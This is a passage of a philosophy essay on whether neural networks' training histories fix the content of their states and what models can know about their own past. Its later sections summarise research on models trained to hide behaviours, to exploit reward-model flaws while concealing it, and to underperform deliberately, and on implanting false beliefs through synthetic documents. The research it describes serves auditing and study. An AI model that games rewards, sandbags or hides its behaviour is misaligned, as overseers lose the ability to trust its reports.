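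They don't have to imply this, because the original's training also explains the weights in a copy. If the merchant's training had ended at 2.5, a copy of the merchant's file would contain 2.5, while the fruit seller's file would still contain 3. Similarly, a young frog has its wiring because of its ancestors' snaps, not its own.

Theories that rely on learning need extending to cover copies. Shea's condition for learned functions concerns what the system itself has produced, and a copy that has just been loaded onto a new machine hasn't produced anything. A defender of the theory could count the original's learning as the copy's, or treat the two as a single system running in two places. Either change seems modest.

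Storage software can save space by keeping only one copy of identical files, which creates an awkward case for the idea of inheritance. Suppose the merchant and the fruit seller rent space on the same server, and the software deletes the fruit seller's file and sends the fruit seller's requests to the merchant's. The remaining file comes from training on yards. But the software did this only because the fruit seller's training had also ended at 3, so the price of apples still helps explain why the fruit seller gets a 3. The file then has two relevant histories, and on a history-based theory its output may have two contents, depending on who asked for it.

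Other networks inherit only part of an earlier network's history. Engineers can merge two networks by averaging their weights, which according to Kwok and colleagues requires that mixtures of the two sets of weights keep the loss low. Both histories then help to explain each weight, although no feedback has acted on the average itself. Compression rounds weights off or removes some of them, but most of the original's history still helps to explain what remains. Distillation trains a new network to imitate an older one's outputs. The new network has its own training history, and the facts that shaped the older network affect it only through those outputs. A merged or compressed network plausibly keeps the contents of those parts that still work as they did in the original, but it is unclear how much of a part has to survive.

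### What a difference in content would explain

The obvious complaint about the yard and apple networks is that the alleged difference between them does nothing:

1. Weight-identical networks give the same outputs to the same inputs.
2. So a difference in content between them can't explain any difference in their outputs.
3. A difference in content is worth recognising only if it helps to explain what a system does.
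4. So there is no reason to say that their contents differ.

The same problem arises for people if what they think depends on their past and their movements depend on the present state of their brains. *It Is What You Think* quotes an example Dretske used to describe this worry. If a brick made in Hoboken breaks a window, where it was made makes no difference to the window breaking. Perhaps what a belief is about is equally irrelevant to what the believer does.

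Dretske's answer was to separate triggering causes from structuring causes. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates the distinction with a thermostat that turns on the heating when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause, and it explains why the heating came on at that moment. The structuring cause is whatever a person once did to connect the thermostat to the heating, and it explains why a drop in temperature turns the heating on at all. Dretske's own example, in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, is a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, but the hardware and the programming are the structuring causes.

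Dretske thought that facts about representation are structuring causes. In his peanut example, what the animal's inner state represents is supposed to explain why that state makes the animal reach right. For the two shops, this view implies rejecting step 3 if "what a system does" covers only its present outputs. An input of 4 triggers an output of 12 in both networks, but the explanation of why it does so is about yards in one network and apples in the other.

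The arithmetic shows that this difference is real. If a yard had been four feet long, the merchant's example would have had a target of 8, and the single step would have taken the weight from 1 to 4. The apple network would still have ended at 3. If apples had instead cost four coins each, the fruit seller's step would have taken the weight from 5 to 4, and the yard network would have ended at 3. The histories therefore explain why each network gives correct answers about its own subject. After the swap, the merchant's file also gives correct apple prices, but only because an apple happens to cost as many coins as there are feet in a yard.

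Ludwig thinks Dretske's account still fails. He first imagines someone who has existed for exactly five minutes, and says we would explain this person's behaviour by their reasons. A historical externalist will reject this for the same reason they reject the intuition about Swampman, and Ludwig doesn't rely on it. He also objects that a belief has no fixed effect. If I believe you have insulted me, I may shout, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on what else I believe and want. A learning process that connected one state to one movement would not explain this variety.

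The second objection has little force against the yard network, where every input passes through the same weight, so training on 2 yards also explains the answer for 4. The objection is more serious for a chatbot. Rewards for factual answers might explain why the chatbot has a state about the Great Wall and why that state leads to "yes" or "no", but they don't obviously explain what the state contributes when someone asks for a limerick about the Wall.

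Ludwig's main objection is that representation comes too late to explain why a state causes a movement. On Dretske's account, a state represents something only after learning has given it control of a movement because of what it indicated. By then it already causes the movement, and the earlier indication explains why. Similarly, the pair of numbers 2 and 6, and the fact about yards behind it, explain why the merchant's weight went to 3. The output had no content from training until the weight had changed.

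One could reply that mentioning a state's content points to the real explanation. Ludwig finds this implausible and asks why we wouldn't simply mention the earlier indication instead. But saying that a heart's function is to pump is a useful short way of referring to the earlier pumping that explains why the heart is there. Talk of what a state represents could be useful for the same reason, although Dretske wanted more than this. He wanted what a belief represents to be a cause of behaviour in its own right.

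A long training run doesn't avoid the problem either. The change at the thousandth step depends on the activations, the weights and the target, and would be the same whether or not the state had acquired content from the first 999 steps. This counts against saying that the state's errors determine what happens next.

Dretske's reply still shows that a network's past explains something about it that its present weights don't. Someone who denies that the two outputs differ in content can accept this. They can say that both networks just triple their inputs, and explain why with the same story about yards and apples. So the reply defeats the objection that history explains nothing, but it doesn't show that history helps determine content. The best reason to think it does is still that a state needs a standard of correctness, which its present workings may not supply, as with the frog and Shea's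 robot. But the merchant only wants to know how many feet of cloth to cut, and present use supplies a good standard for that.

### Verdicts on four duplicates

Fodor's asymmetric dependence theory is also ahistorical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that Fodor used it to try to solve problems like the one about cats and paper without appealing to functions. Roughly, a state is about cats if paper causes it only because cats do, and not the other way round. On this theory, content depends on how the causal connections are related, not on how they came about, so duplicates with the same connections have the same content.

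The table applies the main theories to four duplicates of the yard network. The first is a copied file, and the second comes from an exact rerun of the merchant's training. The third comes from training on data about tricycles and wheels that produce the same updates. The fourth has a weight of 3 because someone drew that number at random. The merchant uses all four in the same way, and each has just answered 12. The table's first two rows assume that gradient descent can confer functions. The rows for Fodor and for deployment functions assume that, on those theories, the original's 12 represents feet.

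| Theory | Copied file | Exact rerun | Trained on forged data | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan, Papineau | 12 feet | 12 feet | 12 wheels | nothing |
| Dretske, Shea | 12 feet, if the original's learning counts as the copy's | 12 feet | 12 wheels | nothing |
| Fodor's asymmetric dependence | 12 feet | 12 feet | 12 feet | 12 feet |
| Functional role inside the network only | three times the input | three times the input | three times the input | three times the input |
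| Deployment function | 12 feet | 12 feet | 12 feet | 12 feet |

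## What a model can know about its own past

The yard network only triples a number, so nobody can ask it about its past, but a chatbot will answer questions about its training. If the content of the chatbot's states depends on that training, its answers could help show what the content is, but only if the training can affect those answers.

### The same answers from different pasts

A language model produces an answer one fragment at a time. At each step, software uses the model's probabilities to pick the next fragment, usually with some randomness. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its fragments:

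P(answer) = P(*x*₁ | *W*, *c*) × P(*x*₂ | *W*, *c*, *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | *W*, *c*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)

Here *W* stands for the weights, *c* for the context (the question and any other text the model receives) and the *x*s for the fragments. The training history doesn't appear in the formula. It can affect the answer only through *W*, or because somebody has written about it in *c*. So if two weight-identical models receive the same context, every factor is the same for both, and every possible answer is equally likely from either. (This assumes that both run on the same software and that their chips round numbers in the same way.)

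Suppose two companies, North and South, happen to have trained models with identical weights, and a user asks each model which company trained it. Each answers "North" with probability *p* and "South" with probability *q*, so North's model is right with probability *p* and South's with probability *q*. Since *p* + *q* can't exceed 1, their average accuracy is at most one half, no better than a coin toss. Letting the models reason in writing first doesn't help, because the text of the reasoning is sampled in the same way. Nor can the user tell from an answer which model gave it. Only a difference in context could distinguish them, for example if each company put its own name in a hidden prompt.

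A historical externalist might object that the same words need not mean the same thing in both models. Oscar and his duplicate on Twin Earth are both right when they say "I'm thinking about water", because each uses the word for the liquid on his own planet. Dretske, in *How Do You Know You Are Not a Zombie?*, accepts an explanation of this from Tyler Burge and John Heil. If you think that you think there is beer in the fridge, the thought about the beer is part of the thought about yourself, so you can't be wrong about its content. Weight-identical models might be right about their own states in this way, if they have thoughts at all. But they couldn't learn anything about their histories from this, just as Oscar can't learn whether the stuff is H₂O from knowing that he is thinking about water. If both models answer "North", they can't both be right in the user's sense of the word.

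### Reliability without telling duplicates apart

If knowing something requires ruling out every possible situation in which it is false, the models can't know who trained them. By that standard, people also know very little about their pasts, because a swamp duplicate of you would say everything you say about your childhood.

A weaker standard requires only that a belief be reliable in realistic circumstances. Grundmann, in *How I know I am not a Zombie*, takes one version from Dretske's early work. A signal carries the information that a claim is true if the signal would not have occurred had the claim been false. To apply the test, we imagine the smallest change to the actual world that would make the claim false. Your experience of a table passes, because without the table you would have seen an empty floor. A scientist could in principle give the same experience to a brain in a vat,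 but the world would have to be very different for that to happen to you, so this possibility doesn't affect the result.

We can apply this test to a chatbot's answers without deciding whether it has beliefs. Suppose North's model answers "North". If South had trained a model in its place, that model would almost certainly have had different weights and might well have answered "South". South's model could have had identical weights, but apart from copies, nobody seems to have produced two models of any size with the same weights and different pasts. So the limit on what duplicates can report doesn't rule out knowledge by the weaker standard. A more realistic worry is that South's model would have had different weights and still answered "North".

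Some details of a network's past fail even the weaker test. The merchant's weight reached 3 after one step and stayed there. An extra hour of training would have left the weight the same, so nothing computed from it could carry information about how long the training lasted. An answer can carry information about the past only if something connects the two. Training may have left a trace in the weights, someone may have told the model about it in a document or a prompt, or the model may have inferred it from other evidence.

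### Traces in the weights

Training can leave a trace of when a model learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) taught a small language model facts about 16,000 famous people, replacing each name with a meaningless string so that the model couldn't rely on earlier training. They divided the people into six groups and trained the model on one group after another. Then they asked the model about the strings and averaged its activations for each group. Along one direction in activation space, the six averages lay in the order of training.

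A linear probe could distinguish people in the first group from people in the last with over 90 per cent accuracy, even for people left out of the probe's training. When all the groups were mixed together from the start, the probes did no better than chance. The order was still detectable after 30 further passes through the mixed data, although accuracy fell to about 63 per cent, against 50 for chance. The researchers suggest that gradient descent may have left the distinction in place because it did no harm.

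A successful probe doesn't show that the model itself can use the information, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues also took a model that had learned two groups of strings, one after the other, and trained it to identify which stage a string came from. It was correct for 79.8 per cent of the strings not included in this extra training. The information was therefore available to the model's own calculations, though nobody has shown that models use it without such training. The experiments were also limited to models of at most 8 billion weights and rather artificial data.

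The trace reflects how much the model was trained on a group as well as how recently, so it isn't exactly a date. When the researchers trained on an early group again, its average moved to the "most recent" end. Training on one group for fifteen passes instead of five moved its average in the same direction, so a group used heavily in training some time ago could presumably look like one used briefly last week. The record of individual questions was much poorer. When each person appeared in both stages but with different questions, probes could identify which stage a question came from only about 60 per cent of the time, and mixed training removed even that signal.

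A network can also carry a trace of its training that doesn't show in its current output. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) looked for complicated passages that appeared only once in a model's training data. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each passage and counted how many edits would turn its continuation into the real one. Some passages seemed forgotten at one point in training but came back later, although the model had not been trained on them again. Adding random noise to the weights could also bring them back. But a model could continue a passage without being able to report that it had been trained on it.

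Other experiments concern what a model has learned to do. According to *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that fine-tuned models can describe behaviour that their training data only illustrated, without any training in describing themselves. The same paper found that a very small change to the weights, called a rank-1 adapter, is enough for this. The adapter adds a second table, built from just two lists of numbers, to a table of weights.

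One experiment suggests that this knowledge is mainly about the model's present rather than its past. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on data known to make models harmful in general, then fine-tuned it again on data known to reverse the effect. The harmful models rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and reversed models rated themselves. The reversed models had also been through the harmful training, but their ratings followed their current behaviour. A model's behaviour is evidence of its past training only as long as later training hasn't changed that behaviour.

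### Adapters that turn traces into reports

Researchers have had more success when they train a model specifically to describe what training did to it. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made 4,760 altered versions of a model, each with a hidden favourite topic. One version, for example, brought basketball into its answers only when the user's message began with a code whose first three digits were a particular sequence. The researchers used 4,660 versions to train a single adapter, a set of extra weights that made each version name its own topic when asked "What topic were you trained on?" They then added the adapter to the remaining 100.

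Another language model scored the answers on a five-point scale. For one of the models tested, asking the question directly scored 1.21, and an investigator's guesses based on twenty ordinary questions scored 1.38. With the adapter, the score was 4.76, and it stayed above 4.5 when the researchers hid the topic behind a kind of trigger that was new to the adapter. In a second experiment, they trained each version of the model on a hundred news stories about a single event, leaving out the headline the stories shared. A new adapter recovered the headlines with a score of 4.22, compared with 1.00 for asking directly.

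Each adapter did poorly on the other's task, though. The one for topics scored 1.25 on headlines, and the one for headlines scored 1.22 on topics. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 right on any of five models. They suspect the code is harder to report because the model would have to work backwards from a mechanism that detects it, whereas the model can name the topic just by setting off the behaviour.

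General knowledge of AI models would not be enough to name 100 different topics, so these reports depend on the particular weights. But a model with an adapter has different weights from the model it describes. The results show that the trace is present in the original weights and that a suitable addition can make it readable, rather like fitting an instrument. The adapter also responds to a change in the weights regardless of what caused it. If someone wrote the same change by hand, as Claude did with the control networks, the adapted model would name the same topic, but any claim that it had been trained on that topic would be false.

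*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used larger models and a much wider range of behaviours, and its adapter worked on models unlike those it was trained on. The adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden, worrying behaviours and extra training not to admit them. An automated investigator was allowed ten guesses about each model, and one correct guess counted as success. It succeeded 59 per cent of the time when it had access to the adapter, against 53 per cent with the next best tool. On behaviours of the kinds used in training, the accuracy of the models' reports rose with size, from 37.7 per cent in a model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3 per cent in one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, accuracy stayed below 10 per cent at every size.

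One of their tests bears directly on content. They used a model whose developers had trained it to exploit the flaws of a reward model, the network that stands in for human raters, and to hide that it was doing so. This training gave it 52 separate habits. It reported 16 of them with the adapter and only 2 without it. It never stated the aim that connected them, which was to score well with the reward model. To decide what the Great Wall state is about under a history-based theory, we need to know what training rewarded, and a list of the resulting habits doesn't include that.

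The adapter also produces false self-reports. When Shenoy and colleagues tested two models that had learned to underperform deliberately, 33.0 per cent of the answers mentioned behaviour of that kind, but so did 15.8 per cent of the answers from models with other hidden habits. An auditor could use the difference as a warning sign, but one answer would hardly be enough to show that a model underperforms deliberately.

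Without such help, models seem to know little about themselves in particular. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how models behaved in nine sets of tests and asked them to predict the results. One set measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, in various school and university subjects. The models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. But a model's behaviour correlated more strongly with its predictions about "capable AI agents in general" (0.28) and with other models' predictions about themselves (0.35).

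A correct self-description may only show that the model has accurate information about what AI systems are usually like. Giving a model the record of its own past results raised the correlation to 0.19, but a different model given the same record reached 0.28. Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned models on their own records. This improved some of the predictions, but it also changed the models' behaviour, so the records were partly out of date and the tuned models were partly describing how they had behaved before.

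### What documents and prompts tell a model

Some facts about training leave no trace in the model by themselves. Gradient descent makes the same changes whoever owns the computers, so a model can identify its developer only if the name appears in the training text or the prompt, or if there is some other clue. Similarly, people know their dates of birth because someone told them.

Models have often got the name wrong. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) collects early cases, including a Google chatbot that, when asked in Chinese, confirmed that Baidu had developed it and denied that Google had. Newer models still make such mistakes. *CAPTA* (2026) put the question "What model are you?" to 25 models ten times each and sorted the 250 answers:

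| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| The exact model | 8.0% |
| The right generation or series | 12.8% |
| Only the right company or family | 43.6% |
| A wrong model from the right company | 10.4% |
| A model from another company | 25.2% |

Asking for an exact name may be a harsh test, since a company may not have chosen the name when it put the training text together. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four models that reason before answering never gave their exact name, but they gave the right model family in 314 of 320 trials.

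A model's correct answer about who trained it can still carry little information. *STEMMA* (2026) used prompts designed to make models misidentify themselves, and found that those that named the wrong developer mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. This is probably because so much text mentions those companies' models or was written by them. If a small company's model would answer "OpenAI" after training on enough of this text, OpenAI's own model might give the same answer for the same reason. That answer would be correct but would fail the weaker standard, because the model could easily have given it if another company had trained it.

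A developer can make the answer more dependable by training the model on statements about itself. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) shows how simple such training can be. The researchers wrote 1,200 short dialogues to give a model one of five conceptions of itself. Each dialogue had a question about the model's identity and an answer that fitted that conception. If the developer tells the truth, the model's answers will be true because of what the developer knows, much as a child's answers about her birthday are true because of what her parents know. The same training would also teach the model false answers if the developer lied.

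Experiments with false facts about the world suggest how a model might come to believe a lie. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), a language model writes 40,000 documents supporting a falsehood, such as that Kansas voters accepted an abortion ban they had in fact rejected. The researchers then train another model on these documents as if they were ordinary text. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that models held the false belief more firmly when the documents agreed with one another and stated it directly. How realistic the documents looked, and which people and institutions they quoted, mattered much less.

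These models gave little weight to the source of a claim, which is a weakness in a listener. A person who hears an odd story about her own birth can ask how the speaker would know. The reliability of what the models learn this way therefore depends almost entirely on whoever chose the documents. There might sometimes be a check, since training of this kind leaves traces that an investigator can read, as the title of *Narrow Finetuning* indicates. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also raise the question, still open, of whether a model could itself notice that it had acquired several of its beliefs at the same time.

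Models with identical weights can still be given different prompts. If North's model receives a true record of its training and South's model receives a true record of its own, each can report its history correctly. But that knowledge comes from the record, and if someone swapped the two records, the models would swap their answers.

### Working it out

A model that nobody has told about its past might infer it. It could reason that if it knows who won one election but not the next, its training text probably ended between the two. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested whether models' knowledge points to a single date, using 18 facts that change regularly, such as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. The researchers worked out which years would make each answer correct, and found that no model's answers pointed consistently to one year. Models fine-tuned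 to follow instructions declined to answer 54 per cent of the questions, and the answers they did give pointed to years closer to the end of their training data.

This is what we would expect from the way training text accumulates. For some years after an Olympics, more documents will mention the earlier hosts than the latest one, so a model that follows the usual pattern in text will tend to place itself too early in time. A model could correct for this bias, but only by using general information about language models.

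A model with tools can also examine its weights from outside. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model found which part of a damaged copy of itself had been corrupted, because the largest weights there were abnormally big. It capped those weights but didn't restore the original values, which the damage had erased. An engineer could have made the same kind of inference from the same file, and the model had no obvious advantage from working on a copy of itself.

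### From thinking to having a past

Historical externalism seems to offer a much quicker way for a thinker to learn about the past, with no need for traces, testimony or evidence:

1. I am thinking.
2. Only things with a suitable past think.
3. So I have a suitable past.

A suitable past is whatever history the theory requires for thought, such as one of selection or learning. The argument is valid, so if you can know the first premise by reflection and the second by doing philosophy, you can know without empirical investigation that lightning didn't create you this morning.

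This seems too easy, because whether a creature has evolved or has ever learned anything looks like a question for fossils, records and witnesses. If historical externalism is true, anyone who believes the conclusion must be right, since something without a suitable past wouldn't believe anything. But that isn't enough to make the belief knowledge. Dretske discusses a similar case in an endnote. Suppose human life depends on a trace of some metal in the blood. If you decide on a whim that your blood contains it, you can't be wrong, since otherwise you would be dead. But he denies that people get knowledge of this kind "for free". Knowledge needs grounds that indicate the fact, and a whim doesn't indicate what is in your blood.

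One reply is to deny that reflection can establish the second premise. Papineau treats the claim that representation involves a history of selection as a discovery, like the discovery that water is H₂O. Someone who knows some chemistry can infer that her glass contains hydrogen because it contains water, and nobody finds this suspicious, since chemists have established what water is made of. The argument about the past is then equally harmless, but it is not much use, because anyone with good scientific evidence that thinkers have histories of selection presumably knows already that people do. This reply suits Papineau better than Davidson, whose reasons for appealing to the past came from reflection on how words get their meaning.

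Dretske suggests denying instead that reflection can establish the first premise. He accepts that you know you are conscious and think, but asks how you know it. When you look in the fridge you see beer, and nothing about the beer shows that you are seeing it. It would look the same in a world where nobody was aware of anything. Similarly, the thought that there is beer in the fridge is about beer and a fridge, and doesn't include the fact that someone is thinking it. The point from Burge and Heil explains how you know *what* you think, given that you think, but not how you know *that* you think.

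The obvious reply is that some things, such as pains, can't exist unless someone is aware of them, so having one proves that you are aware. Dretske answers by inventing the word "crock" for a rock that you see. If you knew that there was a crock in your garden, you could conclude that you were conscious. But a crock looks like any other rock, so to know that it is a crock you must already know that you see it. He thinks the same is true of pains. If pain is awareness of some condition of the body, that condition could also occur in a creature that wasn't aware of it, and you couldn't tell from the condition which creature you are.

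The relevant creature for the historical argument is Swampman. If historical externalism is true, the states inside his head are just like yours but have no content. He has everything you find when you look inward, apart from content itself. So a historical externalist has a particular reason to doubt that looking inward can establish the first premise.

Millikan reaches a similar position for different reasons. In *How We Make Our Ideas Clear* (2014) she writes that her own thought "must be discovered in nature". On her view, we know our own minds on the same general principles as we know anything else, though perhaps through different channels, so reflection doesn't guarantee that an apparent thought has a content, or that a word keeps the same meaning throughout an argument. The argument here fails, even if both premises are true, if "thinking" means whatever seems to be going on when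 you reflect in the first premise and having states with content in the second.

Grundmann thinks Dretske gives up too soon. On Dretske's own account of information, you can know that you are thinking if your belief is based on something in you that wouldn't be there if you weren't thinking. You don't have to be aware of anything that shows you are thinking. Grundmann proposes that the functional role of your states meets this condition. On Dretske's theory, the history that gave your states their content also gave them this role. Without that history the role would almost certainly be missing, since Swampman is only a remote possibility. So the role carries the information that your states have content, and a belief based on it can count as knowledge.

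Robert Nozick's definition of knowledge gives the same result more directly. It requires, among other things, that you wouldn't hold the belief if it were false. A creature without content has no beliefs, so your belief that you have a mind automatically meets this condition. If historical externalism is true, so does your belief that you have a suitable past, and you would know about your past without the argument or any evidence. Anyone who shares Dretske's suspicion of knowledge gained without evidence therefore has a reason to require more for knowledge than Nozick does.

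Grundmann's proposal does better here because it relies on a real connection between past and present. Well-organised creatures hardly ever arise by accident, so being well organised is good evidence of a history of selection or learning. But historical externalism adds nothing to this evidence, since a functional role theorist, who thinks Swampman has thoughts, can accept it just as readily. The evidence also comes from what we know about how organised things arise rather than from reflection.

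A network's organisation is also weaker evidence of its history than an animal's is. A network that plays Breakout well might have been trained, but Astra could equally have written its weights. If nobody had trained such a network, the most likely alternative might be that someone wrote it with much the same organisation, so its organisation wouldn't carry the information that it had been trained. Nobody has written the weights of a full-sized chatbot by hand, so a chatbot's organisation is still good evidence that it was trained, but it doesn't show whether the training rewarded truth or approval.

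A chatbot can also print the armchair argument, and a network that got identical weights by chance would be equally likely to print it. On the historical view, the first network may be stating a sound argument while the second states nothing, even though a user would see the same three lines from both.
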